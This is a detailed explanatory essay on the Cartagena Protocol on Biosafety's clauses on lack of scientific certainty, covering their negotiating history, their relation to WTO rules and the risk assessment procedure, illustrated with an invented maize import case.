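# The Cartagena Protocol's clauses on lack of scientific certainty, and whether similar clauses could serve for AI

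## The Protocol, the trade rules and the dispute over uncertain evidence

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety is a treaty on the movement of genetically modified organisms between countries. Governments adopted it in January 2000, and it entered into force in September 2003. Under its central mechanism, advance informed agreement, the exporter or the exporting state must notify the importing state before the first shipment of a modified organism meant for release into the environment, such as seed for planting. The importing state then assesses the risks and decides whether to consent. Articles 10(6) and 11(8), the certainty clauses, apply when scientists cannot tell how large the risk is. They state that a lack of scientific certainty does not prevent a state from deciding on the import, and so from refusing it.

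Most states that joined the Protocol also belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules usually require them to support restrictions on food or plant imports with scientific evidence. A refusal that is lawful under the Protocol may therefore still lead to a trade dispute. The Protocol's clauses on lack of scientific certainty are also a possible model for rules on frontier AI systems (those at or near the most capable level of their time), since governments may have to decide whether to admit such systems before anyone can measure the dangers.

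### Living modified organisms and the harms feared from them

The *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2000, Centre for International Law text) applies to living modified organisms (LMOs), which Article 3 defines as living organisms with a novel combination of genetic material obtained through modern biotechnology. Modern biotechnology means laboratory work on genetic material outside the organism, or the fusion of cells from different taxonomic families, where the technique overcomes natural barriers to reproduction and is not part of traditional breeding. Inserting a bacterial gene into maize therefore produces an LMO, but crossing two maize varieties does not. The organism must also be able to pass on or copy its genetic material, so the modified maize's kernels count, while its flour falls largely outside the Protocol.

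*An Explanatory Guide to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (Mackenzie, Burhenne-Guilmin and colleagues, 2003) lists the main fears about living modified organisms (LMOs). One is gene flow, in which pollen from a modified crop may fertilise a wild relative, whose offspring then carry the inserted gene. A modified organism might also spread like an invasive species, or harm species that its makers never meant to affect. Supporters of the technology expect environmental benefits. Crops that produce their own pesticide could reduce spraying, and higher yields could reduce the pressure to turn forest into farmland. Refusing an LMO can therefore also be bad for the environment.

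The monarch butterfly became the best-known example of harm to other species. Bt maize carries a bacterial gene that makes it poisonous to the corn borer, a pest. Böckenförde, in *The Operationalization of the Precautionary Approach in International Environmental Law Treaties* (2003), recounts a 1999 laboratory study in which fewer monarch caterpillars survived on milkweed leaves with pollen from Bt maize than on leaves with ordinary maize pollen. One later study, at pollen levels closer to those in the field, seemed to confirm the harm, but most of a group of studies for the US Department of Agriculture in 2001 suggested that the threat was quite limited. A government deciding on an import application in 1999 would have known from the first study that the pollen could kill caterpillars, but not how many wild caterpillars would eat enough of it to die.

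### Precaution: permission or duty

Under environmental law's long-standing principle of prevention, the authorities assess the likely harm from an activity, then forbid the activity, attach conditions or accept the risk. Mackenzie and colleagues explain that this approach assumes clear evidence about the consequences. Lawyers developed the idea of precaution in the 1970s for cases where the evidence is incomplete or scientists disagree.

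The version that treaties and lawyers cite most often is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, a non-binding statement that governments adopted at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under Principle 15, states facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" are not to use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. They are to apply this precautionary approach according to their capabilities, so poorer states can do less.

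This wording leaves much open. Governments have no agreed general definition of scientific uncertainty, and treaties phrase precaution differently; Böckenförde reports that some writers have counted 14 versions in international environmental documents. In all of them, precaution means accepting more mistaken restrictions on harmless products in order to avoid admitting harmful ones. Restricting a harmless product burdens the industry and deprives the public of any benefits, while the harm from a product wrongly admitted falls on people or ecosystems.

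A rule about uncertainty may permit a state to act or require it to. Suppose a state receives an application to import modified maize seed, and its scientists cannot tell how far the inserted gene would spread among wild relatives. A permissive rule would let the state either refuse the seed or admit it, while a mandatory rule would forbid admitting it without safeguards.

The certainty clauses permit a government to restrict an import but do not require it to. Commentators disagree about whether this becomes a duty in serious cases, because Article 1 of the Protocol incorporates Principle 15 into the treaty's objective. Nathalie Bernasconi-Osterwalder, a lawyer who writes on trade and the environment, suggested in 2001 that the right to restrict an import becomes an obligation once the stricter conditions of Principle 15 are met. Böckenförde disagrees. He argues that Principle 15 only stops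 governments from using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, and that they may still have other valid reasons to do nothing.

Böckenförde's reading fits the words better. The opposing view has some support in Principle 15, under which states "shall" widely apply the approach, but the reference to each state's capabilities weakens that support. The disagreement hardly matters to a government that wants to refuse an import, since it only needs to be allowed to. It would matter to campaigners who wanted to force an unwilling government to refuse.

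### What WTO members owe each other

A state that joins the WTO accepts trade agreements that limit its freedom to restrict imports. Broadly, members promise not to treat one member's goods worse than another's, or worse than comparable goods of their own, and not to ban imports except on recognised grounds such as protecting human, animal or plant life. Import restrictions on LMOs often fall under the SPS Agreement, the WTO agreement on measures against food, pest and disease risks. A member may choose how much protection it wants, but it must base its restrictions on scientific evidence and a risk assessment. Where the evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 allows a temporary restriction, called a provisional measure.

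These rules exist to make disguised protectionism harder. A government that wants to shield its farmers from foreign competition can easily call the competing crop dangerous, and requiring evidence tests that claim. But the requirement can also be a problem for a government that honestly fears a new organism and cannot yet prove the harm. Outsiders may struggle to tell the two refusals apart, since both rest on a possible danger and incomplete evidence.

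Mackenzie and colleagues point out that the WTO had a mandatory and binding procedure for settling disputes, while the Protocol had none. An exporting state could therefore bring a case against an importing state before a WTO panel. Governments that wanted a right to refuse LMOs worried that the WTO agreements would, in practice, determine whether they could.

### From the Biodiversity Convention to Montreal

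The Protocol grew out of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), a 1992 treaty on conserving and using living nature. According to the CBD Secretariat's *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (2003), the official record of the negotiations, some governments wanted the Convention to make a biosafety protocol compulsory. Others would only promise to consider one, and Article 19(3) contains that weaker promise. In November 1995, the Parties to the Convention met in Jakarta and decided to start negotiating a protocol.

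The later dispute had its roots in the Jakarta mandate. Negotiators had to take Principle 15 into account, but they also had to avoid overriding other international legal instruments in the area and keep unnecessary damage to biotechnology research to a minimum. A working group led by Veit Koester of Denmark met six times between July 1996 and February 1999. According to Mackenzie and colleagues, the draft had 43 articles after the fifth meeting. Fifteen were entirely in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed, and another 650 brackets enclosed words and phrases elsewhere.

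The governments meant to finish negotiating in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999. Koester replaced the bracketed draft with his own compromise text, in which a lack of full scientific certainty or scientific consensus would not prevent a state from prohibiting an import. The delegates could not agree on this text or any alternative, and they suspended the meeting. Tewolde Egziabher of the Ethiopian delegation complained at the close that everyone had compromised "but for one small group of countries", according to GRAIN, an organisation that supports small farmers.

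He evidently meant the Miami Group, one of the five negotiating groups that had formed by then: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, Uruguay and the United States. The group had a clear interest in the rules. In 2001 the United States, Argentina and Canada planted 96 per cent of the world's area of genetically modified crops, according to Mackenzie and colleagues' guide. The group did not want the articles on import decisions to mention precaution, and at the final session it proposed deleting the reference. Opponents of such a reference argued that the Protocol was already precautionary, because nobody had proved any specific damage from LMOs. They also feared that importing states would use precaution as cover for protectionism.

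The Like-Minded Group, which included most developing countries and China, wanted precaution in the operative rules. African states had called for the precautionary principle from early in the talks. Supporters stressed that LMOs were new and that people had little experience with them, especially in the environments of developing countries. They argued that even a proper risk assessment could leave uncertainty, and that a state should then be free to protect itself.

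The European Union took the same side. In 1998 it proposed writing precaution into the Protocol's objective, and in Montreal it submitted the text that became Article 10(6). Its draft covered uncertainty about the existence and nature of harmful effects, but Böckenförde notes that those words were removed after the Miami Group objected.

Japan, Mexico, Norway, South Korea and Switzerland formed the Compromise Group, which Singapore and New Zealand later joined. The group suggested negotiating precaution together with the trade questions, whereas the Like-Minded Group wanted to negotiate precaution separately. Norway had earlier supported language that would let a state refuse an LMO if the state had too little information. The fifth group was made up of Central and Eastern European states, many of which were then preparing to join the European Union.

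Juan Mayr, Colombia's environment minister, kept the talks alive through informal meetings in Montreal and Vienna during 1999. The formal session resumed in Montreal on 24 January 2000 with over 750 participants from 133 governments and from industry, science and campaign groups (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 24–28 January 2000*, 2000). The working party on trade issues began to consider precaution only on 27 January, with a day left on the timetable (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Daily report for 27 January 2000*, 2000). On the last evening protesters outside the hall chanted "Shame on the Miami Group!", and SUNS (2000), a news bulletin on trade and development, reported that precaution and the relationship with other treaties were thought to be the most difficult points.

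The delegates adopted the Protocol at 4:50 the next morning, 29 January 2000. Importing states obtained clauses on lack of scientific certainty in the operative articles, though these were worded more narrowly than the European Union had proposed. The Protocol refers throughout to a precautionary "approach", a compromise from Cartagena that meant governments did not have to agree that precaution is a principle of law. The Miami Group's side had also sought a savings clause, which preserves rights and obligations under other treaties. The negotiators moved their compromise on this into the preamble.

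### Who joined and who stayed out

The Protocol entered into force on 11 September 2003, ninety days after the fiftieth ratification. A Party is a state, or the European Union, that has accepted the Protocol as binding. The CBD Secretariat's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety Ratification List* (2026) lists 173 Parties as of 6 July 2026. The Parties still meet regularly, and in October 2026 they met in Yerevan as part of a wider biodiversity conference. The CBD Secretariat's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) reports that the conference's decisions included one on the risk assessment of LMOs.

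Most of the Miami Group never joined the Protocol. *Parties to the Cartagena Protocol and its Supplementary Protocol*, a table on the Protocol's public online register, the Biosafety Clearing-House, lists Argentina, Canada and Chile as having signed but never ratified. Australia and the United States did not sign. The United States could not have joined without first ratifying the Convention on Biological Diversity, which it has never done. Uruguay became a Party in 2012, the only member of the group to do so. But Brazil, which is also a large crop exporter, has been a Party since 2004.

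Argentina, Australia, Canada and the United States have not joined the Protocol, so they have not accepted its duty to notify an importing state or its clauses on lack of scientific certainty. All four belong to the WTO, where they can challenge a state that refuses their exports.

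## What Articles 10(6) and 11(8) allow, and when each applies

Articles 10(6) and 11(8) use almost the same words but cover different shipments, and some shipments fall under neither. Which article applies depends on what the importer intends to do with the organism. A cargo of modified maize kernels falls under Article 10(6) if farmers will sow it, and under Article 11(8) if a mill will grind it.

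| Shipment | How the importing state decides | Clause on lack of certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Seed, live fish or other LMOs for release into the environment | Advance informed agreement | Article 10(6) |
| LMOs for food, feed or processing | Its own law, or the reduced procedure in Article 11(6) | Article 11(8) |
| LMOs for a closed laboratory or similar facility | Its own law | None |
| LMOs passing through to another country | Its own law | None |
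| Human medicines that another international agreement or organisation addresses | Its own law | None |

### Seed and other organisms for release

Under Article 7 of the Protocol, in the Centre for International Law text, advance informed agreement applies before the first intentional shipment of an LMO for "intentional introduction into the environment", which includes seed for field trials. Mackenzie and colleagues point out that "first" is ambiguous. The importing state's consent might be needed only once for each organism, or again whenever the same organism arrives from a new exporting country.

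Some organisms meant for release are exempt from the procedure. Under Article 7(4), the Parties can jointly exempt LMOs they consider unlikely to have adverse effects. Under Article 13, a single state can waive the procedure for imports into its own territory if adequate safety measures apply. An official should check whether either exemption applies before relying on Article 10(6).

Read literally, the certainty clauses also cover only imports from other Parties, because Article 3 defines "import" as movement into one Party from another. That excludes maize from the United States and Argentina, which never joined the Protocol. Article 24 requires only that trade with such countries be consistent with the Protocol's objective. A state can still refuse their maize under its own import laws and argue that precaution is part of that objective, but the argument is less direct than it would be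 against a shipment from Brazil, which is a Party.

### Food, feed and processing

Bulk grain was one of the hardest subjects in the negotiations. Those who wanted to exempt it from advance informed agreement argued that people would eat or process the grain, so it posed no threat to biodiversity, and that a consent procedure would make farm trade slow and expensive. Most developing countries replied that grain can spill during transport and someone may plant it.

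The negotiators settled on a separate procedure in Article 11. A Party that approves an LMO for domestic use must post the details on the Biosafety Clearing-House within fifteen days if the organism may be exported for food, feed or processing. Exporters do not have to notify the importing state, so its officials must watch the Clearing-House unless its own law requires exporters to give notice. The approving Party must also send the information in writing to any state that has told the Convention's Secretariat it lacks access to the Clearing-House.

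Article 11(4) confirms that a state may decide on grain imports "under its domestic regulatory framework", if that framework is consistent with the Protocol's objective. The condition is stricter for seed, because a state that uses its own procedure must keep it consistent with the whole Protocol. Under Article 11(8), uncertain evidence does not prevent a state from refusing grain. The clause supplies no procedure, so a government that expects to use it would be wise to include in its own law a power to refuse imports on incomplete evidence.

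Many poorer states had no such law when the Protocol was adopted. Article 11(6) lets a developing country, or one with an economy in transition, declare through the Clearing-House that before the first import it will make a decision based on a risk assessment, within a predictable period of at most 270 days. Mackenzie and colleagues think that a state whose only relevant rules are general quarantine procedures can also make this declaration.

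Article 11's reduced procedure does not set a start date for the 270 days or provide for extending them. Article 11(7) treats a state's failure to decide in time as neither consent nor refusal, whereas the rule for seed is only that silence is not consent. An exporter with a shipload of maize would therefore not know whether it could unload. Mackenzie and colleagues recommend that states pass a law specifying whether a first import needs written consent.

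### Laboratories, transit and medicines

Article 3 defines contained use as an operation inside a facility or other physical structure, where specific measures effectively limit the organisms' contact with the outside environment and their impact on it. Growing modified bacteria in a sealed fermentation tank is an example. In the negotiations, Canada, the European Union, Norway and Switzerland at first wanted to exclude organisms meant for contained use from the Protocol, according to the CBD Secretariat, while most developing countries wanted it to cover every intended use. Under the compromise in Article 6(2), the Protocol covers these organisms, but advance informed agreement does not apply to them.

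The exemption applies only if the contained use meets the importing state's standards. If a laboratory falls short of them, the shipment is again subject to advance informed agreement, and Article 10(6) applies. A state can therefore narrow the exemption by setting demanding standards. The European Union, for example, sorted contained uses of modified micro-organisms into four classes, from negligible to high risk, and assigned containment levels to them. The Protocol does not settle whether the exemption applies in a state that has no standards. An importer could argue that it does because there are no standards to breach, and the state could answer that it does not because there are no standards to meet.

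Containment can also end after the organism arrives. Mackenzie and colleagues note that the Protocol does not oblige an exporter to ensure that an organism sent to a laboratory stays there. If a later release is possible or likely, they think the importing state may be justified in requiring advance informed agreement from the start.

Article 6(1) exempts organisms in transit from advance informed agreement, but the country of final destination keeps its rights under that procedure. A country the organisms pass through may still regulate their transport, and even require its consent, under its general right to control its territory. The same rule covers cargo that changes ships in port, which small island states had worried about in their own ports.

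Article 5 goes further for many human medicines, excluding their movement between countries from the whole Protocol and not only from the consent procedure. This exclusion applies only if the organism is itself a medicine for humans, such as a vaccine made from a modified micro-organism, and another relevant international agreement or organisation addresses it. The Protocol still covers veterinary vaccines and crops that produce drugs. It does not specify how fully the other body, most likely the World Health Organization, must have dealt with the product.

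Articles 5 and 6(2) preserve a state's right to require a risk assessment of any LMO before deciding on its import. A state can therefore refuse a laboratory organism or a modified vaccine under its own law, but it cannot cite Article 10(6), because that clause is part of the procedure from which these organisms are exempt.

### The shared wording, phrase by phrase

Because the clauses cover "lack of scientific certainty," a state can refuse an LMO without first proving that it is harmful. But under Annex III, which governs risk assessment, a lack of knowledge or consensus does not necessarily indicate a particular level of risk, an absence of risk, or an acceptable risk.

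The uncertainty must come from **"insufficient relevant scientific information and knowledge,"** meaning a gap in what scientists know. Mackenzie and colleagues explain that the gap may concern the organism, the receiving environment, or how the two interact. A country with unusual wild plants could therefore rely on the absence of local studies even if farmers elsewhere have grown the crop for years. A government that has ample evidence but dislikes the result could not use the clause. It is harder to say whether the clause applies when many good studies conflict. The government could argue that the conflict itself shows a lack of knowledge, but its case would be stronger if it could name the missing data. Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement contains a similar condition.

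In the phrase "extent of the potential adverse effects", "potential" helps the state because the harm need not have happened anywhere, but "extent" may limit it. On a strict reading, the state must first identify a harmful effect, such as the spread of an inserted gene into wild maize, and may be uncertain only about how large it would be. On a looser reading, the extent could be zero, so doubt about whether there is any harm would also count. The drafting history favours the strict reading, because the negotiators removed the European Union's reference to the existence and nature of harmful effects. A cautious government would therefore describe a specific way the harm could occur.

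The feared harm must be **"in the Party of import"**, meaning the Party into whose territory the LMO is to be brought. This helps a state whose environment differs from the exporter's. For example, a country where maize has wild relatives can point to a risk that would not arise in a country without them. The clause does not help a state that wants to protect a neighbour's forests or objects to how the exporting country farms.

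Under both clauses, the harm must also be to the conservation and sustainable use of biodiversity, "taking also into account risks to human health". According to Mackenzie and colleagues, the phrase about health can mean that health risks count only when they result from harm to biodiversity, or that they count on their own, so that allergenic pollen or unsafe food would be enough. The choice between these readings matters most under Article 11(8), since concerns about modified food are usually about the health of the people who eat it. Mackenzie and colleagues conclude that each Party has some latitude until the Parties agree on an interpretation.

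Under both clauses, lack of scientific certainty "shall not prevent" a state from taking a decision. The other requirements still apply, so a state that refuses seed must have a risk assessment and give reasons. Neither clause creates the power to refuse. For seed, that power comes from Article 10(3), which lets a state approve the import with or without conditions, prohibit it, ask for more information or take more time. Article 10(6) refers back to this list, but Article 11 has no such list for Article 11(8) to refer to, so the options for grain depend on the state's own law.

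The Protocol does not define "as appropriate". An importing state will read the phrase as letting it choose between a ban and milder conditions. An exporter will read it as requiring the response to fit the risk, and can cite Article 16(2), under which states impose measures based on risk assessment "to the extent necessary to prevent adverse effects". Both readings are arguable. A refusal would be most open to challenge if it banned grain completely when a simple condition, such as milling it at the port, would remove the danger.

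A decision under either article must be meant to "avoid or minimize" adverse effects on biodiversity or health. "Avoid" supports an outright refusal, and "minimize" supports conditions such as a minimum distance between the modified crop and its wild relatives. Neither article covers a refusal meant to protect farmers from cheap imports, however uncertain the science.

### Weaker conditions than Principle 15

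Unlike Principle 15, the certainty clauses do not require that the threatened damage be serious or irreversible, or that the measures be cost-effective. A state may therefore refuse a modified crop that might reduce an insect population for only a few seasons, and it does not have to show that the refusal costs less than the damage it might prevent.

The clauses are narrower than Principle 15 in other ways. Principle 15 does not restrict the cause of the uncertainty, and it is not limited to harm within the territory of the state that acts. It also refers to lack of "full" scientific certainty, while the clauses omit "full". An exporter could therefore argue that a small remaining doubt is not enough to invoke the clauses, though they do not state how much doubt they require.

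An exporter would have a weak argument for bringing the missing conditions back through Article 1, which incorporates Principle 15 into the Protocol's objective. The normal rules of treaty interpretation do require a reader to consider a treaty's purpose, but the negotiators cited Principle 15 in the preamble and in Article 1 and still left its conditions out of the clauses on import decisions. They also knew that the wording differed from Principle 15, because the CBD Secretariat records that the Miami Group wanted to delete the draft clause partly for that reason.

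Mackenzie and colleagues call Article 10(6) one of the most explicit examples of the precautionary approach in any multilateral environmental agreement. That fairly describes its place in the treaty, since the clause applies to a decision that a named authority must make. But its wording came out of a hard negotiation in which the importing states gave up several phrases that would have helped them.

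### How the negotiators reached the wording

South Africa and Norway, in proposals for the working group's third meeting, first suggested letting a state prohibit an import if it had too little information, without using the word "precaution". A reference to the precautionary principle appeared at the fourth meeting, in a bracketed paragraph. Koester's compromise text of February 1999 contained the version that became draft Article 8(7).

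Informal talks in Vienna that September did not take up precaution as a separate issue. When Juan Mayr asked for comments in Montreal on 27 January 2000, the groups still disagreed. The Miami Group wanted to delete the paragraph, which it also considered superfluous. The Like-Minded Group and the Central and Eastern European states could accept it as it stood, while the European Union and the Compromise Group wanted to find suitable wording. Mayr gave the task to the group already working on trade issues, and the delegates agreed on the final text after informal consultations the next day.

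The importing states kept an operative clause that the Miami Group had wanted to remove, but they lost the reference to scientific consensus in Koester's draft. The final clause also replaced the draft's "prohibiting" with the more neutral "taking a decision, as appropriate", and it tied the uncertainty to insufficient information and to the extent of the effects.

It is less clear whether anyone made a concession elsewhere in return. The CBD Secretariat reports one other change that delegates agreed at the same time, the deletion of draft Article 8(6), under which the Parties would have cooperated to decide when a shipment could not proceed without explicit consent. The Secretariat does not explain which side wanted the deletion or describe it as a trade for the compromise on the savings clause, though that compromise could plausibly have been part of a wider bargain.

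According to Mackenzie and colleagues, the negotiators copied the language of Article 10(6) into Article 11(8) without further debate. They bargained mainly over the procedure for grain. In Cartagena, the Like-Minded Group had proposed that advance informed agreement should cover all LMOs, with each importing state free not to apply it to grain. The Miami Group wanted to exclude grain, and the European Union wanted the Parties to decide at their first meeting. The Compromise Group then suggested a separate procedure for grain.

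Mayr's draft of December 1999 built on that suggestion, but would have allowed shipments to any Party that had not responded within 270 days. The Like-Minded Group and the Compromise Group both objected to treating silence as consent. The final text kept grain outside advance informed agreement and gave importing states the right to decide under their own law, the protection of Article 11(8), and a rule that silence does not mean consent.

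### Social and economic grounds under Article 26

Article 26 also allows a government to take "socio-economic considerations", such as effects on people's livelihoods, into account when it decides whether to import an LMO. This ground does not depend on scientific uncertainty, but the considerations must arise from the LMO's impact on biodiversity.

Suppose a community grows and saves its own varieties of maize. If pollen from imported modified maize could change those varieties, and the community would lose seed or farming traditions that depend on them, Article 26 lets the government weigh that loss. The article gives special attention to the value of biodiversity to indigenous and local communities. It does not apply if the imported maize would merely be cheaper and put local farmers out of business, because that harm comes from competition. Mackenzie and colleagues think a potential impact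 on biodiversity can count, so a government could combine Article 26 with Article 10(6) or 11(8) when scientists cannot tell how far the pollen would spread.

According to the CBD Secretariat, African states proposed much broader risk assessments that would also cover lost employment and market opportunities, the replacement of traditional crops, and effects contrary to a community's ethical or religious values. They also proposed requiring seven years' notice before an export. Most developed countries considered these effects too vague or a purely domestic concern, and the Protocol left them out.

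Countries that feared new trade barriers also insisted on wording that requires states to use Article 26 "consistent with their international obligations". For a WTO member, those obligations include the WTO's trade agreements. Articles 10(6) and 11(8) contain no such wording. A government with both kinds of concern would therefore do better to base its refusal on the uncertain harm to biodiversity and use the social and economic effects as supporting reasons.

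## How a state assesses the risk, decides and reviews its decision

For seed and other organisms meant for release, the Protocol's procedure begins with the exporter's notification and can end, years later, with a review of the decision. In an invented example, a seed company wants to ship insect-resistant maize to a country where wild relatives of maize grow near the fields. The exporting and importing countries are both Parties. Nobody has planted this maize in the importing country, so there are no local field data. That country's biosafety authority receives the notification on 1 March 2027, and its officials are inclined to refuse.

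| Date in the invented case | Step | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The authority receives the notification | Article 8 |
| 30 May 2027 | Last day to acknowledge it (90 days) | Articles 9 and 10(2) |
| 1 July 2027 | The authority asks for more data, and the clock stops | Article 10(3)(c) |
| 29 October 2027 | The data arrive, and the clock restarts | Article 10(3)(c) |
| 26 November 2027 | Original last day to decide (270 days) | Article 10(3) |
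| 25 March 2028 | New last day to decide, after the 120-day pause | Article 10(3) |

### Notification and acknowledgement

Article 8 of the Protocol (Centre for International Law text) requires the exporting state to notify the importing state's authority in writing, or to make the exporter do so. The exporting state must also make exporters legally responsible for the accuracy of what they submit. Annex I lists what the notification must contain at least, including the identity of the organism and its parents, the inserted gene, the intended use and the quantity.

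Three other items in Annex I are especially useful to a state that may refuse the import. The notification must state whether the exporting country has banned or restricted the organism, report the results of any notifications to other countries, and include an existing risk assessment. In the invented case, the company's assessment relies on trials in a country without wild relatives of maize, so the officials can immediately see that it provides little evidence about effects on those relatives.

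The authority has until 30 May to acknowledge the notification in writing. The acknowledgement must give the date of receipt and state whether the notification appears complete. It must also tell the notifier whether the state will follow its own law or the procedure in Article 10.

Article 10(2) also requires the state to tell the notifier, by the same date, whether the shipment may proceed only with the state's written consent or after at least 90 days without it. The second option amounts to tacit approval, so officials who might refuse should choose the first and say so in the acknowledgement.

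Otherwise, a state does not agree to a shipment by failing to acknowledge the notification or failing to decide on time (Articles 9(4) and 10(5)). The company could not ship its maize merely because 26 November had passed. But the state would have missed a deadline and would have no written reasons to show if the exporting country complained.

### Who carries out the assessment and who pays

Article 15(2) requires the importing state to ensure that a risk assessment is carried out, but the state may require the exporter to do it. Under Article 15(3), it may also make the notifier, which can be either the exporter or the exporting state, pay for the assessment. The Protocol has no rule for an exporter that refuses to do the assessment, though the importing state could withhold its consent.

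These powers matter most to a country with few scientists and a small budget. But the company has an interest in the result. In the invented case, the authority could design the field survey itself, make the company pay for it and ask an independent botanist to check the findings.

The company may ask the authority to keep some of its information confidential, but under Article 21(6) a general description of the organism and a summary of the risk assessment cannot be confidential. The authority can therefore publish both when it consults the public, which Article 23(2) requires it to do in accordance with its own laws.

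### The steps of an Annex III assessment

Annex III sets out the method for assessing risk. The assessors first identify new characteristics of the organism that could harm biodiversity, also taking human health into account. They estimate how likely each harm is, which depends on how far the local environment will be exposed to the organism, and evaluate how serious it would be. They combine these two judgments to estimate the overall risk. They then advise whether the risk is acceptable or manageable and, where necessary, identify ways to manage it. Annex III does not require them to express the risk as a number.

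In the invented case, the new characteristic is a protein that kills certain insects. The assessors would look at harm to insects other than the pest, as in the monarch butterfly studies, and at gene flow to the wild relatives. To judge how likely gene flow is, they would need to know how close the wild plants grow to the maize, whether the two flower at the same time and whether their crosses produce fertile seed.

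The consequences depend on whether the gene would help the wild plants. *Risk Assessment and Precaution in the Biosafety Protocol* (Hill, Johnston and Sendashonga, 2004) explains that this varies with the trait. A gene for tolerating herbicide gives no obvious advantage to wild plants that nobody sprays, but a gene for insect resistance can help them. In an experiment the paper cites, such a gene reduced insect damage to wild sunflowers and increased their seed production. If the same happened in the wild relatives of maize, the plants might spread and crowd out other species. The sunflower result makes this plausible but does not show that it would happen.

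Under Annex III, assessors should also consider the organism's risks in the context of those posed by the unmodified parent in the environment likely to receive it. Ordinary maize, for example, may already cross with its wild relatives, so the authority has to ask what difference the inserted gene makes rather than treat every cross as a new harm.

The assessment should be specific to the case, and Annex III lists the local climate, ecology and biodiversity among the points to consider. The company's existing report may still be good evidence about the protein, but it cannot show what will happen among wild plants that do not grow where the company ran its trials.

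### What to do about missing knowledge

Under paragraph 4 of Annex III, missing knowledge does not necessarily indicate either danger or safety. The company should not argue that its maize is safe merely because nobody has found any harm, nor should the authority treat a lack of research as evidence of high danger. The words "should not necessarily" mean that the paragraph discourages these inferences but does not forbid them.

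The company's mistake is easy to make because of how scientists usually test for effects. As Hill and colleagues explain, researchers start by assuming that there is no effect and abandon that assumption only if the data are convincing. A small or noisy study can therefore miss a real effect. A field trial with a 30 per cent chance of detecting a real effect would miss it seven times in ten. An official who reads that a trial "found no significant difference" should ask how large a difference had to be for the trial to detect it.

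When the level of risk is uncertain, paragraph 8(f) of Annex III says the authority can ask for more information on the point of concern, take measures to manage the risk, or monitor the organism in the receiving environment. For the maize, it could request a survey of the wild plants or require a minimum distance between them and the crop. To monitor the maize, it would have to admit at least some of the seed, which is risky if nobody could remove the gene from the wild population afterwards.

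Refusal is not on this list, so an exporter could argue that a state must try the listed options before it bans an organism whose risk is uncertain. The argument is weak, because the paragraph says only that uncertainty "may be addressed" in these ways, and Article 10(3) lists prohibition among the possible decisions. Still, a ban is harder to challenge if the authority explains why the milder options would not work.

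Article 16(4) adds a weaker duty. States must try to ensure that any LMO has undergone a period of observation suited to its life cycle or generation time before its intended use. Maize completes its life cycle in one season, but several generations of wild plants might pass before an inserted gene became common among them. The Protocol does not fix the length of the observation or require it to take place in the importing country.

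### Whether a state may refuse without any risk assessment

The Protocol's text seems to bar a state from refusing seed without a risk assessment. Article 10(1) requires decisions to accord with Article 15, which requires an assessment for decisions under Article 10, including prohibitions. Article 10(6) lets a state refuse despite scientific uncertainty, but it does not remove the duty to assess. Nor does Article 2(4), which lets a state protect biodiversity more strictly than the Protocol demands, but only through action consistent with the Protocol.

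The assessment need not be long or expensive. Article 15(1) requires it to be scientifically sound and to take account of at least the information in the notification and other available scientific evidence. It does not have to include new field trials. If little evidence exists, the assessors can describe the possible harm, explain what they do not know and conclude that nobody can yet estimate the risk. The authority can then rely on Article 10(6).

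The duty to assess most plausibly applies before a final approval or prohibition, not before a request for more information. Article 10(3) lists such requests among the decisions a state can make, so on a literal reading the state would have to finish the assessment before it could ask for the data the assessment needed. Annex III supports the narrower reading because it provides for information gaps that emerge during the assessment.

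The rules for grain are looser. Article 15(2) mentions only decisions under Article 10. Article 11(6) requires an Annex III assessment from a state that uses the reduced procedure, but no article expressly requires one from a state that decides under its own import law. Such a state could apparently refuse grain without an assessment and not break any express rule of the Protocol. This would be unwise for a WTO member, because WTO rules have their own requirements on risk assessment.

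### How assessment and precaution fit together

Hill and colleagues argue that a state can base its decision on science and also be cautious where the science is uncertain, though some critics see a contradiction in asking for both. On their account, risk assessment describes the possible harms and how likely they are, while precaution is the decision-makers' attitude towards accepting a risk. Two governments could accept every finding in the same assessment of the maize, and one could admit the seed while the other refused it, without either making a scientific mistake.

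Two of the three authors worked at the Convention's Secretariat but wrote in a personal capacity. Their account fits the Protocol's structure, which places the assessment method in Annex III and the certainty clauses in the articles on decisions. It also explains why a refusal can be reasonable when the assessors have not found a high risk.

One account attributes the Miami Group's distrust of precaution partly to differences in how governments worked. Officials in the United States were used to opponents contesting any decision based on ambiguous findings, so they favoured formal assessments with as much quantitative data as possible. Most other countries had less adversarial systems.

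Another objection is that scientific assessment is biased against precaution, because researchers assume there is no effect until they have proof of one. Hill and colleagues accept that studies often miss real effects, but they point out that wrongly reporting an effect can also do harm. They propose that assessors describe the uncertainty in full and leave the judgement to the decision-makers. But an assessment that reported "no effect found" without mentioning the weakness of the trials would push the decision towards approval before any official had considered how much risk to accept.

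Hill and colleagues also reject the view that precaution means refusing every organism until scientists are completely certain it is harmless. Complete certainty is practically impossible, so states would always refuse and the assessment would serve no purpose. The Protocol's detailed rules on assessment and approval would make little sense if precaution meant this.

In practice, the roles of assessor and decision-maker overlap. Under Annex III, assessors recommend whether the risks are "acceptable or manageable", and whether a risk is acceptable depends on values. Hill and colleagues concede that assessors usually take some part in the decision, but stress that the text calls only for a recommendation from them. Values also affect earlier choices about which harms to study and how much evidence to demand. The argument shows that a state can assess a risk scientifically and still refuse out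 of caution, but not how cautious it may be, which depends on the rest of the Protocol and on trade law.

### Deciding within 270 days

The 270 days run from the date the authority receives the notification, so in the invented case they end on 26 November 2027. By then the authority must send the notifier and the Biosafety Clearing-House a written decision of one of the kinds listed in Article 10(3).

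The days an authority spends waiting for information it has requested do not count towards its deadline. Suppose that on 1 July 2027, after 122 days, the authority asks the company for a survey of the wild plants near the main maize-growing districts, and the company delivers it 120 days later, on 29 October. The authority still has 148 days and must decide by 25 March 2028. If the company never replied, the deadline would never arrive and the maize would stay out of the country.

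Officials should make such a request expressly and in writing. The period in Article 10(3) runs from receipt of the notification, and the paragraph contains no separate rule for incomplete notifications. If an authority merely notes in its acknowledgement that some data are missing, the period could continue to run.

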